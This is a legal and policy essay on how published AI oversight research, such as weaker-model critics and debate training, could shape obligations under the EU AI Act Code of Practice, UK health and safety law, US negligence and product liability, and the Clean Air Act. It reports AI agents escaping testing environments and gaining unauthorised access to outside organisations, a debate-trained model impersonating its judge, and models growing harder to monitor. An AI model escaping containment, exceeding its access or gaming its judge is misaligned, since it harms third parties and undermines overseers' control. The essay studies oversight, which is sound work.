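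Measure 7.6 also requires a provider to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that events have materially undermined the report's justification. The examples include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods", so a convincing paper could trigger an update without any official amending the Code. The wording again favours evaluation, since the list doesn't mention better mitigations. A paper showing that a mitigation fails would count more easily than one presenting a better mitigation, because it suggests that the original assessment was wrong.

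Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to comply must keep a record of why it chose that method and provide the record on request. This is useful to a regulator, but the signatory has to justify only the method it picked and need not list the ones it rejected. It may also wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the material, which makes it easy to construct a tidy explanation afterwards.

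Outsiders will see little of this, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. If a debate paper changed a company's decision, or an official used one to challenge a company, the researchers might never find out.

### The German ladder and the Kalkar decision

German law has used a similar distinction for decades. Its statutes set technical requirements at one of three levels: the *generally accepted rules of technology*, the *state of the art*, or the *state of science and technology*. The Federal Constitutional Court explained the differences in its Kalkar decision of 8 August 1978, about a permit for a fast-breeder nuclear reactor. A lower court had doubted whether parliament could leave such an important matter to open wording. The Constitutional Court upheld the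 statute, reasoning that a fixed list of precautions would go out of date and that open wording lets protection improve as knowledge does.

Where a statute refers to accepted rules, the court said, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think. That is easy to apply, but the law will always lag behind technical progress. The Code's definition of best practice works in much the same way as accepted rules. Where a statute refers to the state of the art, general acceptance is no longer decisive, so the authority can require more than the industry normally does. The court acknowledged the disadvantage that officials must then decide who is right in disputes between engineers. The Atomic Energy Act uses a stricter standard, the state of science and technology. This standard requires whatever precaution is necessary according to the latest science, and the authority must refuse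 the licence if nobody can yet build that precaution.

The comparison supports the idea that a regulator can demand a method the industry hasn't accepted, but it gives less support for demanding one shown only in the laboratory. Germany's main statute on air pollution and noise defines the state of the art as advanced processes whose practical suitability appears assured. The criteria in its annex include successful trials of comparable processes in operation and the balance between cost and benefit. Debate training on contest mathematics would probably not meet that definition. The Code's definition doesn't require practical suitability and explicitly mentions research, so on its face it covers results that would be too early to qualify under the German statute. Lawyers used to the older meaning may still ask for proof that a method works in practice, though German definitions don't bind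 anyone who interprets the EU's Code.

The Code also has a rule similar to the strict one in the Atomic Energy Act. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A developer with no workable way to oversee a dangerous model therefore can't use the immaturity of the science as an excuse. However, signatories write and apply their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a German reactor operator needed a licence from a public authority.

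Kalkar also helps interpret the first recital's requirement that a less advanced method "conclusively" rule out a risk. The German court refused to require absolute certainty even for a nuclear reactor, because that would forbid almost any use of technology. It held that citizens have to live with risks so remote that practical reason excludes them. Officials who apply the Code will probably need to limit "conclusively" in a similar way.

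### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and best practices the industry agrees on. This resembles the Code's definition of best practice, and developers only have to describe their approach, so the law does not directly require a method that no company uses. The law can still bind a developer that adopts a method voluntarily. If a company committed in its framework to checking its coding agents by debate, California could penalise it for failing to do so, at least until it published a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

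New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian model, including its reference to standards and best practices. It is stricter about safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, but it doesn't refer to leading research that the industry hasn't yet accepted.

Illinois' SB 315 relies on independent audits. Auditors who check only whether a company kept its own promises have no reason to consult research on oversight methods such as debate. They would need to know what else the company could have done if they also had to judge whether those promises were adequate. None of the three state laws has an equivalent of the Code's "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, but a court hearing a negligence claim might still ask what a careful developer would have known.

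### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published the next day, reports that the Office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office began by requesting information from providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) covered them on 26 August.

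Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how external evaluation should work because, Virkkunen said, models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to assess. This guidance may matter more to researchers than the questions, since officials can use it to say what a good test looks like.

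Two incidents over the summer gave the requests some urgency. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies and had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, but she says her own outlet had not verified the report (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

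The same article reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing, which the agents were undergoing when they escaped. That reading could put much oversight research outside the Act, possibly including debate during training, which takes place before a model reaches the market. Article 55 counts against it, because point (b) covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The argument is weaker still for companies that signed the Code, because they recognised in its first recital that appropriate measures extend to development before release. Even if the lawyers are right, a provider would still have to justify the finished model after placing it on the market.

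DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies answered the August questions and that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more on 6 November. Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. She told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations remain possible.

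One of the Commission's November questions comes close to scalable oversight. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the companies confirm those reports, an official could reasonably ask what they have tried instead, and could find alternatives in published experiments. No public evidence shows that officials have yet asked why a company passed over a particular method. By early December, the AI Office had also not announced any fines, evaluations of its own or restrictions on a model.

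Asking such questions well requires the kind of technical judgment that the German court said officials would need. The Code's drafters supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the results of model evaluations.

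## "Reasonably practicable" and reasonable care in the courts

Courts, like officials, can ask why a developer didn't use an oversight method. After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the developer took enough care. Judges have long had to decide when a business must adopt a precaution that its competitors don't use. Their decisions have usually depended on what the precaution costs, how well it works and how likely the harm was. Oversight experiments can provide evidence on cost and effectiveness.

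### The British test

In 1949 the widow of a miner named Edwards won a claim against the National Coal Board after the side of an underground roadway collapsed on him. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner was liable for a breach unless it could prove that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that this phrase was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and had a defence only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to the Wikipedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the deciding factor was that only some roadways needed shoring up and the Board had not assessed which ones.

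The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same phrase to employers in general. It qualifies both their general duty to employees in section 2 and their duty to third parties in section 3 (SHP, 2023). According to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, the older cases still influence how people understand the phrase, although an injured person cannot bring a civil claim for breach of the general duties. The state enforces these duties, partly by prosecution. In a prosecution, *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. UK Parliament's *Health and safety breaches proof* records that a minister, Harold Walker, refused to move this burden to the prosecution because defendants will already have considered what was practicable. His reason applies well to AI companies, since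 a developer knows far more about its model and the alternatives than a prosecutor could.

A developer that employs people in Britain has these duties like any other employer, and section 3 could in principle cover an AI agent that endangers strangers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of the Act, notes a 1993 appeal decision that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors need not wait for an injury. But the Act protects only health, safety and welfare, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that steals data without endangering anybody.

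### How much is grossly disproportionate

Suppose a precaution costs *C* a year and cuts the yearly probability of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*, and the accident would do harm worth *L* in money. The employer must take the precaution unless

$$C > k\,(p_0 - p_1)\,L, \qquad k > 1$$

Without *k*, the right-hand side is the expected harm that the precaution removes. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls *k* the disproportion factor. Its example is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

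Elsewhere, HSE acknowledges that it has no formula for *k* and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what determines it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A contributor to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a thread on a safety practitioners' forum, says the House of Lords dropped the word "grossly" in a similar case in 1954, which would bring *k* closer to 1. HSE's inspectors still apply the stricter test, which includes the word.

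Under HSE's rules, an AI company could count the running costs of an oversight method and any lasting loss of output, which covers extra computing and reduced capability. It couldn't argue that it can't afford the method, because HSE ignores a company's ability to pay. If courts followed the rail regulator ORR, which assesses disproportion separately for each activity, the company also couldn't reject an inexpensive check by adding up the cost across every agent it runs. Delay is harder to classify. HSE treats income from oil left in the ground during repairs as postponed rather than lost, but a model released three months late may have permanently lost its lead.

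### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose a company supplies an AI agent that writes control software for hospital infusion pumps, and a smaller model approves the agent's changes. The company is considering adding a separate critic of the kind Elasky and colleagues tested. All the figures here are hypothetical. Without the critic, there is a 1% chance each year that a fault will kill patients. That harm is valued at £20 million, so the expected harm is £200,000 a year. Let *k* be 5, which lies between HSE's figures for low and high risks to the public.

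| Evidence available | Yearly cost of the critic | Share of risk removed | Expected harm removed | Cost ÷ harm removed | Is the critic due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | £400,000 | 20%, a guess | £40,000 | 10 | No |
| An experiment shows that one short critique is enough | £100,000 | 20%, a guess | £40,000 | 2.5 | Yes |
| An experiment shows a larger effect | £400,000 | 50% | £100,000 | 4 | Yes |
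| An experiment on these two models shows no effect | £400,000 | 0% | £0 | No finite ratio | No |

A demonstration can therefore create a duty by lowering the cost estimate or by making a larger reduction in risk credible. It can also give the company a defence, as in the last row. This is realistic, since a critic failed to help in some of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried.

The "No" in the first row is not secure, because HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that the precaution was unreasonable. Here the limit is £200,000 and the critic costs twice that, so an inspector could reject the company's defence even without an experiment. A good experiment would still leave less to argue about, but someone would have to show that a result from contest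 programming applies to pump software, and that fewer wrong approvals would mean fewer accidents.

### When nobody knows the probability

Records of past faults would give the pump company some idea of the probability of an accident. Nobody has comparable records for an AI agent that escapes control and does harm on a large scale. Suppose, again hypothetically, that an oversight method costs £1 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a disaster worth £10 billion, and that *k* is 10. The developer must adopt the method if the yearly probability of disaster is at least

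$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 0.2 \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

If one expert puts the probability of the disaster at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, the most the developer would have to spend is £200 million a year by the first estimate and £2,000 by the second. Sensitivity analysis exposes this disagreement but can't resolve it. More experiments on oversight wouldn't resolve it either, because they measure what a method costs and how well it works, not how likely the disaster would be without it.

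Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't easily prove that a precaution is disproportionate if it can't estimate the probability of harm. But if courts applied that burden strictly, developers would have to take every precaution with some plausible effect, and none could ever show that it had done enough. HSE limits the inquiry to reasonably foreseeable hazards, so developers would probably argue that the hazard wasn't foreseeable. After the incidents of summer 2026, a company would struggle to claim that nobody could foresee an agent breaking out of its testing environment. A court might still find a £10 billion disaster too speculative, although HSE says that whether to consider an unlikely event depends on its consequences.

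Inspectors usually avoid the calculation. HSE says most of its judgements probably consist of comparing what a company does with relevant good practice. A company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. This favours established methods, much as the EU Code's definition of best practice does. However, HSE also tells its staff that a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough, and that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A new oversight method would thus have to be justified on cost at first. If inspectors later accepted it as good practice, a company would find it much harder to refuse it on grounds of cost.

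### American courts and the neglected precaution

US judges reached a similar view of industry practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, while the masters of other tugs had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand rejected the owners' defence that receivers were not yet standard equipment, writing that a whole trade may lag in adopting "new and available devices" and that the courts must finally decide what care is required.

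The decision is weaker support for oversight research than it first appears. Receivers were cheap and on sale, and some tugs already carried them, so no owner had to be the first to use them. Hand also observed that the trade had no settled custom about them. Debate is known mainly from experiments, so if a plaintiff cited it, the developer could fairly reply that the method was new but not yet available.

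In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, Hand put the test as a formula. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

This is in effect the British rule with *k* equal to 1, and the plaintiff normally has to prove the carelessness. In the third row of the table, a British court would require the critic, but a court that applied Hand's formula strictly would not. Like the British rule, the formula gives no result when nobody knows *P*.

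An American plaintiff must usually also show that the precaution would probably have prevented the particular harm, which is a serious obstacle for methods that work only some of the time. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings cut approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, so the average result would not show that a critic would probably have caught a particular error. The plaintiff may have a better option with AI than with tugs, because if the developer kept the faulty code, an expert could run the critic on it and see whether it flags the fault. The developer would then reasonably object that the expert already knew where the fault was when choosing the critic.

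Oversight research has a better chance of influencing claims about defective products. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. According to the official commentary, the plaintiff doesn't need a prototype, and a jury may find a defect even if no manufacturer had adopted the alternative. Expert evidence that the manufacturer could practically have adopted it at the time of sale can be enough. A published experiment that states a method's cost is useful to such an expert if the method would have worked on the product in question.

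Whether an AI system is a "product" under these rules is still open to dispute. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed. She was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, so she did not compare the company's safeguards with any oversight method it might have used. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never made that comparison.

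### What California's SB 813 changed

EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* reports that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies from avoiding liability by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A developer sued there therefore has to argue about its own conduct.

The 26 March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a complete defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct, if they had certification from a private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee objected that immunity discourages care and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. By May 2025, certification would only have created a presumption of reasonable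 care, which a plaintiff could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The governor signed a version without either protection on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state designate independent organisations that assess AI risks, using criteria due by 1 January 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. Failure to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. In a claim for harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

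This gives oversight research a modest role in court. Applicants must tell the state which methods they propose to use, and the state must revise its criteria to reflect technological developments and emerging best practices. An auditor could therefore test whether a developer's weaker model catches a stronger one's errors, and the developer could later cite the audit as evidence of care. A plaintiff could also cite the audit if it found that the check failed. The earlier versions would have been worse for research because a certified developer would have had less reason to care about any method its certifier did not require.

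### Knowledge that a manufacturer could have reached

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Under the Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product, whether or not it was careless. Commercial software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but not solely because a better one exists. A claimant therefore couldn't win merely by showing that a rival company oversees its model more carefully.

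The manufacturer has a defence, usually called the development-risk defence, if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anybody to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the previous directive in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Commission had complained that the British version let manufacturers rely on the normal precautions of their industry. The Court dismissed the complaint for lack of proof, but said that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research, regardless of industry practice or what the manufacturer knew. That knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and the Court left national courts to decide what "accessible" means.

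Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, contrasted research published in an international English-language journal with a paper in a Chinese journal that never circulates outside its region. By that standard, a free English-language paper on a subject that AI companies follow closely is plainly accessible, while an unpublished result in a rival's laboratory probably isn't. Publication can therefore have a legal effect even if no regulator reads the paper.

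The defence depends on whether anybody could have discovered a defect, not whether anybody could have fixed it, so the content of a paper matters too. A paper that shows how to detect hidden sabotage narrows the defence directly, but a paper on a new training method narrows it only if it also reveals a fault. Kenton and colleagues' paper on debate training reveals one, because it describes a model that learned to impersonate its judge. A developer that trains with a similar judge would now struggle to say that nobody could have known to look for this. The documented failure probably narrows the defence more than the remedy does.

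The new Directive also extends the defence to the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, including any time it can supply updates. On the more natural reading, a company that runs a model on its own servers can't rely on what was known at launch and must keep up with research published after release. The defence may not be available everywhere, since member states can depart from it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*.

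A claimant with a plausible case can also make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. This could include internal tests of methods the manufacturer rejected, which the Code does not require it to list. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect exists once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

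These rights belong to individuals and cover death, injury, and damage to property or data not used professionally. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, the company would have to sue under another law.

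## "Adequately demonstrated" technology in US air pollution law

Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act lets a regulator act earlier than courts and on a whole industry. Courts hear liability claims only after somebody has suffered harm, and they decide them one defendant at a time. Under Section 111, if a pollution control works at one plant or a few, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can use it as the basis for a limit that every new plant of that kind must meet. Congress wrote the section in 1970, and EPA and industry have argued ever since about how much proof a technology needs before it can support a limit. A similar law for AI could let a regulator use a published oversight experiment to require AI companies to do better.

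### From a working device to a legal limit

EPA starts by listing a category of sources, such as cement plants, that contributes significantly to dangerous air pollution. It then looks for the "best system of emission reduction". Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 7411*, the head of EPA must determine that the system is "adequately demonstrated", taking into account its cost, energy requirements and other effects on health and the environment. EPA then works out how far a plant with that system could cut its emissions and expresses this as a number, such as pounds of dust per ton of raw material.

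The plant's owner must meet the numerical limit but can use a cheaper method to do so, because the U.S. Code (2014) bars EPA from requiring any particular technology. As an exception, subsection (h) lets EPA prescribe equipment or work practices when pollution can't practicably be measured. For existing plants, EPA issues guidelines and the states set the standards. EPA must review its standards for new plants at least every eight years.

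Lawyers call a rule *technology-forcing* if it demands performance that the industry doesn't yet routinely achieve. Section 111 is a mild example, because somebody must already have shown that the technology works. The same 1970 legislation went further with cars, demanding a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by the 1975 model year, although no manufacturer had a device that could deliver it. The full standard was delayed and weaker interim limits applied, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year onward. An AI law modeled on the car standard would set a required level of oversight and leave companies to find a method. It would not legally depend on an oversight demonstration, though legislators might be more willing to pass it if they had seen one.

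### How much proof the courts wanted

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards, first interpreted "adequately demonstrated" in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). EPA had limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into them, relying partly on tests of two kilns with fabric filters. Manufacturers argued that EPA could impose a limit only if existing plants could already meet it. The court disagreed because Section 111 concerns new plants. It held that EPA may project what those plants will be able to achieve, provided that the projection is reasonable and not a "crystal ball" inquiry. EPA has less freedom to project if the limit applies at once than if the industry has a few years to prepare.

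EPA nevertheless had to reconsider the standard because of how it had handled its evidence. It released the details of its tests only after adopting the limit. An engineer working for one manufacturer then recalculated the first Pennsylvania test and raised the result from about 0.20 pounds to 0.40, which would put the kiln over the limit. EPA didn't respond to the recalculation. The court held that an agency can't base a rule on data that it largely doesn't disclose, and sent the standard back for EPA to respond. According to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975), the court upheld the standard after EPA responded.

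The cement manufacturers also wanted EPA to show that the benefits of cleaner air exceeded the cost of the filters. The court did not require this, partly because the benefits were so hard to quantify. It was satisfied by EPA's estimate that pollution controls would make up about 12% of the investment in a new plant and 5% to 7% of its operating costs, and by a study for the agency which found that the industry could pass these costs on to its customers. Once a category is on EPA's list, the cost test depends mainly on whether the industry can afford the precaution. This may be the most attractive feature of section 111 for AI, because the British and American negligence tests require an estimate of how likely an accident is, which nobody can supply for an AI agent that escapes control.

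About ten weeks after the cement decision, the same court ruled on a technology with a much thinner American record. Dual absorption passes the gas in a sulphuric acid plant through a second round of treatment, so that less sulphur dioxide escapes. When EPA ran its tests, only one plant in the United States used it. EPA set a limit of 4.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid, while the industry wanted 6.5. In the D.C. Circuit's *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges went through EPA's evidence piece by piece:

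| Evidence for the 4.0-pound limit | Result, in pounds per ton | Weight the court gave it |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's tests at the American plant | Under 2.0 | Very little, because the plant was running at about 52% of capacity |
| Published figures from three European plants | Under 3.0 on average | Very little, because nobody had reported how hard the plants were running |
| The owner's own readings near full capacity | 4.6 on average over 19 readings, with 2.7, 3.5 and 4.0 on three occasions | Enough to uphold the limit |

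The plant therefore failed to meet the limit on average, but the limit still stood. The court held that the system must be adequately demonstrated and the standard must be achievable, but that no plant has to be able to meet the standard at all times and in all circumstances. The judges discounted the foreign results because a crucial detail was missing, not because the results came from abroad.

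The court was stricter about transferring a result from one kind of plant to another. Some acid plants burn refinery waste instead of pure sulphur, and EPA had no evidence that dual absorption worked on them, so the court refused to treat it as demonstrated there. A chemical scrubber did work on such plants. EPA had tested the only American waste-burning plant that used one, at close to full capacity, and had measured emissions of 2.59 and 2.85 pounds. But the scrubber also produced up to 52 pounds of liquid waste per ton of acid, or nearly 20 tons a day at a large plant. EPA had hardly considered where the waste would go, and the court made it reconsider.

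The court treated early technology most leniently in the same decision. EPA had based a limit for coal-fired boilers on a lime scrubber that narrowly missed the limit in tests. The court accepted the technology because prototype tests and equipment makers' guarantees supported EPA's prediction that it would meet the limit.

In 1980, the D.C. Circuit returned EPA's standard for lime kilns to the agency because EPA had not shown that the few kilns it tested were representative of the industry. Kiln owners already used fabric filters, scrubbers and electrostatic devices, and EPA had named all three as best systems, according to the copy of the decision on Justia. A standard can therefore fail for lack of representative tests even when it relies on well-established devices, although evidence from a single plant can be enough for a new device.

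*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned EPA's requirement that new coal-fired power stations remove up to 90% of their sulphur dioxide emissions. Utilities objected that existing scrubbers did not reliably achieve this with high-sulphur coal. EPA replied that specific changes in design and operation would enable scrubbers to meet the requirement, and the court held that the agency could count on such improvements if it had substantial evidence that they were feasible. Where emissions were already low, EPA required only 70% removal, partly to leave room for dry scrubbing, a cheaper technique that utilities had barely tried at full scale. Environmental groups wanted 90% everywhere. The court upheld the lower figure, allowing EPA to consider whether a standard would encourage innovation.

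In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the court let EPA extrapolate from evidence in another industry. EPA had based its limit on nitrogen oxides from industrial boilers on selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn the oxides into nitrogen and water. The method had a track record on coal-fired power stations but very little of one on industrial coal boilers. The court accepted the extrapolation because EPA had explained why the boilers were similar enough. It also said it would accept EPA's balance of costs and benefits unless the costs were exorbitant.

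These courts required either measurements under working conditions or a reasoned argument for why a result would transfer, but the technology never had to be in common use. The dispute over carbon capture tested the limits of this approach.

### The dispute over carbon capture

Carbon capture and storage removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust gas and pumps it underground. In 2015 EPA limited new coal-fired plants to 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which a plant could meet by capturing roughly a fifth of its emissions. The main example was Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan, Canada, where a unit of about 110 megawatts began capturing carbon in October 2014. Critics argued that a single subsidised unit with less than a year of operation demonstrated very little.

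Subsidies mattered because the Energy Policy Act of 2005 bars EPA from treating a technology as adequately demonstrated "solely" because facilities that received assistance under the Act have used it. EPA read this as allowing it to count such facilities if it had other evidence too. Opponents thought it had to ignore them entirely, and no court settled the question. The provision didn't cover Canadian subsidies, so EPA could cite Boundary Dam on either reading, but most large American projects had federal support.

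A companion rule of 2015, the Clean Power Plan, covered existing plants. It rested partly on shifting production from coal to cleaner sources, an approach the Supreme Court rejected in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). According to Mondaq's *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits* (2026), the Court held that Congress had not authorised EPA to set emission caps by moving generation from one kind of plant to another. The Court relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The decision pushed EPA back toward rules based on equipment that makes an individual plant cleaner.

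EPA's next rule, in April 2024, set a deadline of 1 January 2032 for existing coal plants intended to run beyond 2038, and new gas-fired plants that would run most of the time, to meet the emission rate that 90% capture would allow. Boundary Dam's equipment was built to capture 90% but had often captured far less, partly because of breakdowns. EPA argued that the equipment had reached 90% at times and that later plants could avoid its known faults, much as EPA had argued about scrubbers in 1979. EPA also cited Petra Nova, a project in Texas that had captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide in the gas it treated but had received a federal grant. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both declined to suspend the rule in 2024, and neither later decided whether EPA was right.

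In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a phrase such as "adequately demonstrated" means. But National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) points out that agencies still receive some deference on factual findings and on choices that Congress leaves to them. Section 111 refers to what the head of EPA "determines", so the agency can argue that Congress left this judgment to it.

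The agency's judgment then changed with its leadership. On 8 January 2025, EPA rejected or partly rejected petitions to reconsider the rule, leaving the standards "in place and undisturbed" (Federal Register, 2025). Nine weeks later, under a new administration, it announced that it would reconsider the standards (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, 2026). In June, EPA (2025) proposed repealing all greenhouse gas standards for power plants or, alternatively, a narrower set that included those based on carbon capture.

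EPA adopted the narrower version on 14 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), the agency found that 90% capture has not been adequately demonstrated, that it costs too much, and that plants could not achieve the required reduction by 2032. EPA also concluded that the pipelines and storage sites were unlikely to be ready in time. The repeal's effective date was 16 November 2026, more than five years before any plant would have had to meet a limit based on 90% capture. Setty (2026) reports in *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* that environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit within hours of its publication, and that a coalition of states and municipalities led by New York followed on 1 October.

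*EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026) quotes the association of investor-owned utilities supporting the repeal of the capture-based standards.

The completed repeal left in place the 2015 limit for new coal plants, which is based on partial capture. EPA has proposed repealing that limit and its other remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants, arguing that section 111 gives it no authority over emissions that affect the global climate. If a court accepted that argument, future administrations would find it much harder to reverse than a finding about technology. EPA (2026) claims savings of up to $310 billion from the completed repeal and $370 million over 20 years from the proposed one. Both figures come from a fact sheet that openly argues for the policy, but the gap is plausible because a limit costs little if hardly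 anyone plans to build the plants it covers.

Too little was built between the two findings to explain the reversal. A phrase like "adequately demonstrated" gives technical evidence legal force, but someone still has to weigh that evidence. When a technology is expensive and has been built only a few times, officials with different priorities can reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same record.

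### AI oversight under the same test

The best candidate for such a test is probably the critic that Elasky and colleagues studied, which helps a weaker model check code written by a stronger one. It is cheap, its effect is measurable, and a company could add it to an existing product.

| Feature | Dual absorption at acid plants, 1971 | Carbon capture at 90%, 2024 | A critic for AI-written code, 2026 |
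|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable output | Pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid | Share of carbon dioxide captured | Share of faulty code approved, if the tester knows where the faults are |
| Comparable class of sources | Plants that burn pure sulphur | Large coal units, at varying distances from storage | Uncertain: the critic helped in three pairings of models out of five |
| Operating record | One American plant and many abroad | Boundary Dam, Petra Nova and smaller projects | No documented record in production |
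| Supplier | Established plant designers | Several equipment makers | Any company that sells a capable model, but no guarantees |
| Known cost | Estimates that the court accepted | Estimates that EPA later rejected | Rough calculations from token counts |

A limit that took effect immediately would probably fail because there is no operating record. The acid plant was a commercial factory running near full capacity, whereas Elasky and colleagues tested critics on contest problems and puzzles. Their result is closer to EPA's readings at 52% of capacity, which were impressive but weren't taken under the conditions the standard was meant for. A regulator could build the record by measuring the critic for several months inside a company that writes real software with AI, and under the reasoning in *Essex Chemical*, one company might be enough.

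The two pairings in which the critic failed are a smaller obstacle. EPA can divide an industry into subcategories, as it did with coal plants in 2024. An AI regulator could similarly limit the rule to systems in which the critic spots errors that the judge misses and the judge checks what the critic says, if further tests confirmed that these conditions matter. Extending the result to AI agents that do research would be much harder. *Lignite* allows extrapolation between similar machines, but nobody can yet explain why a method that works on code with known answers should work on tasks without them.

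Debate training is further from being "adequately demonstrated". A regulator that based a rule on Google DeepMind's result would repeat EPA's mistake in *Portland Cement*, because opponents could not check the proprietary data behind the result.

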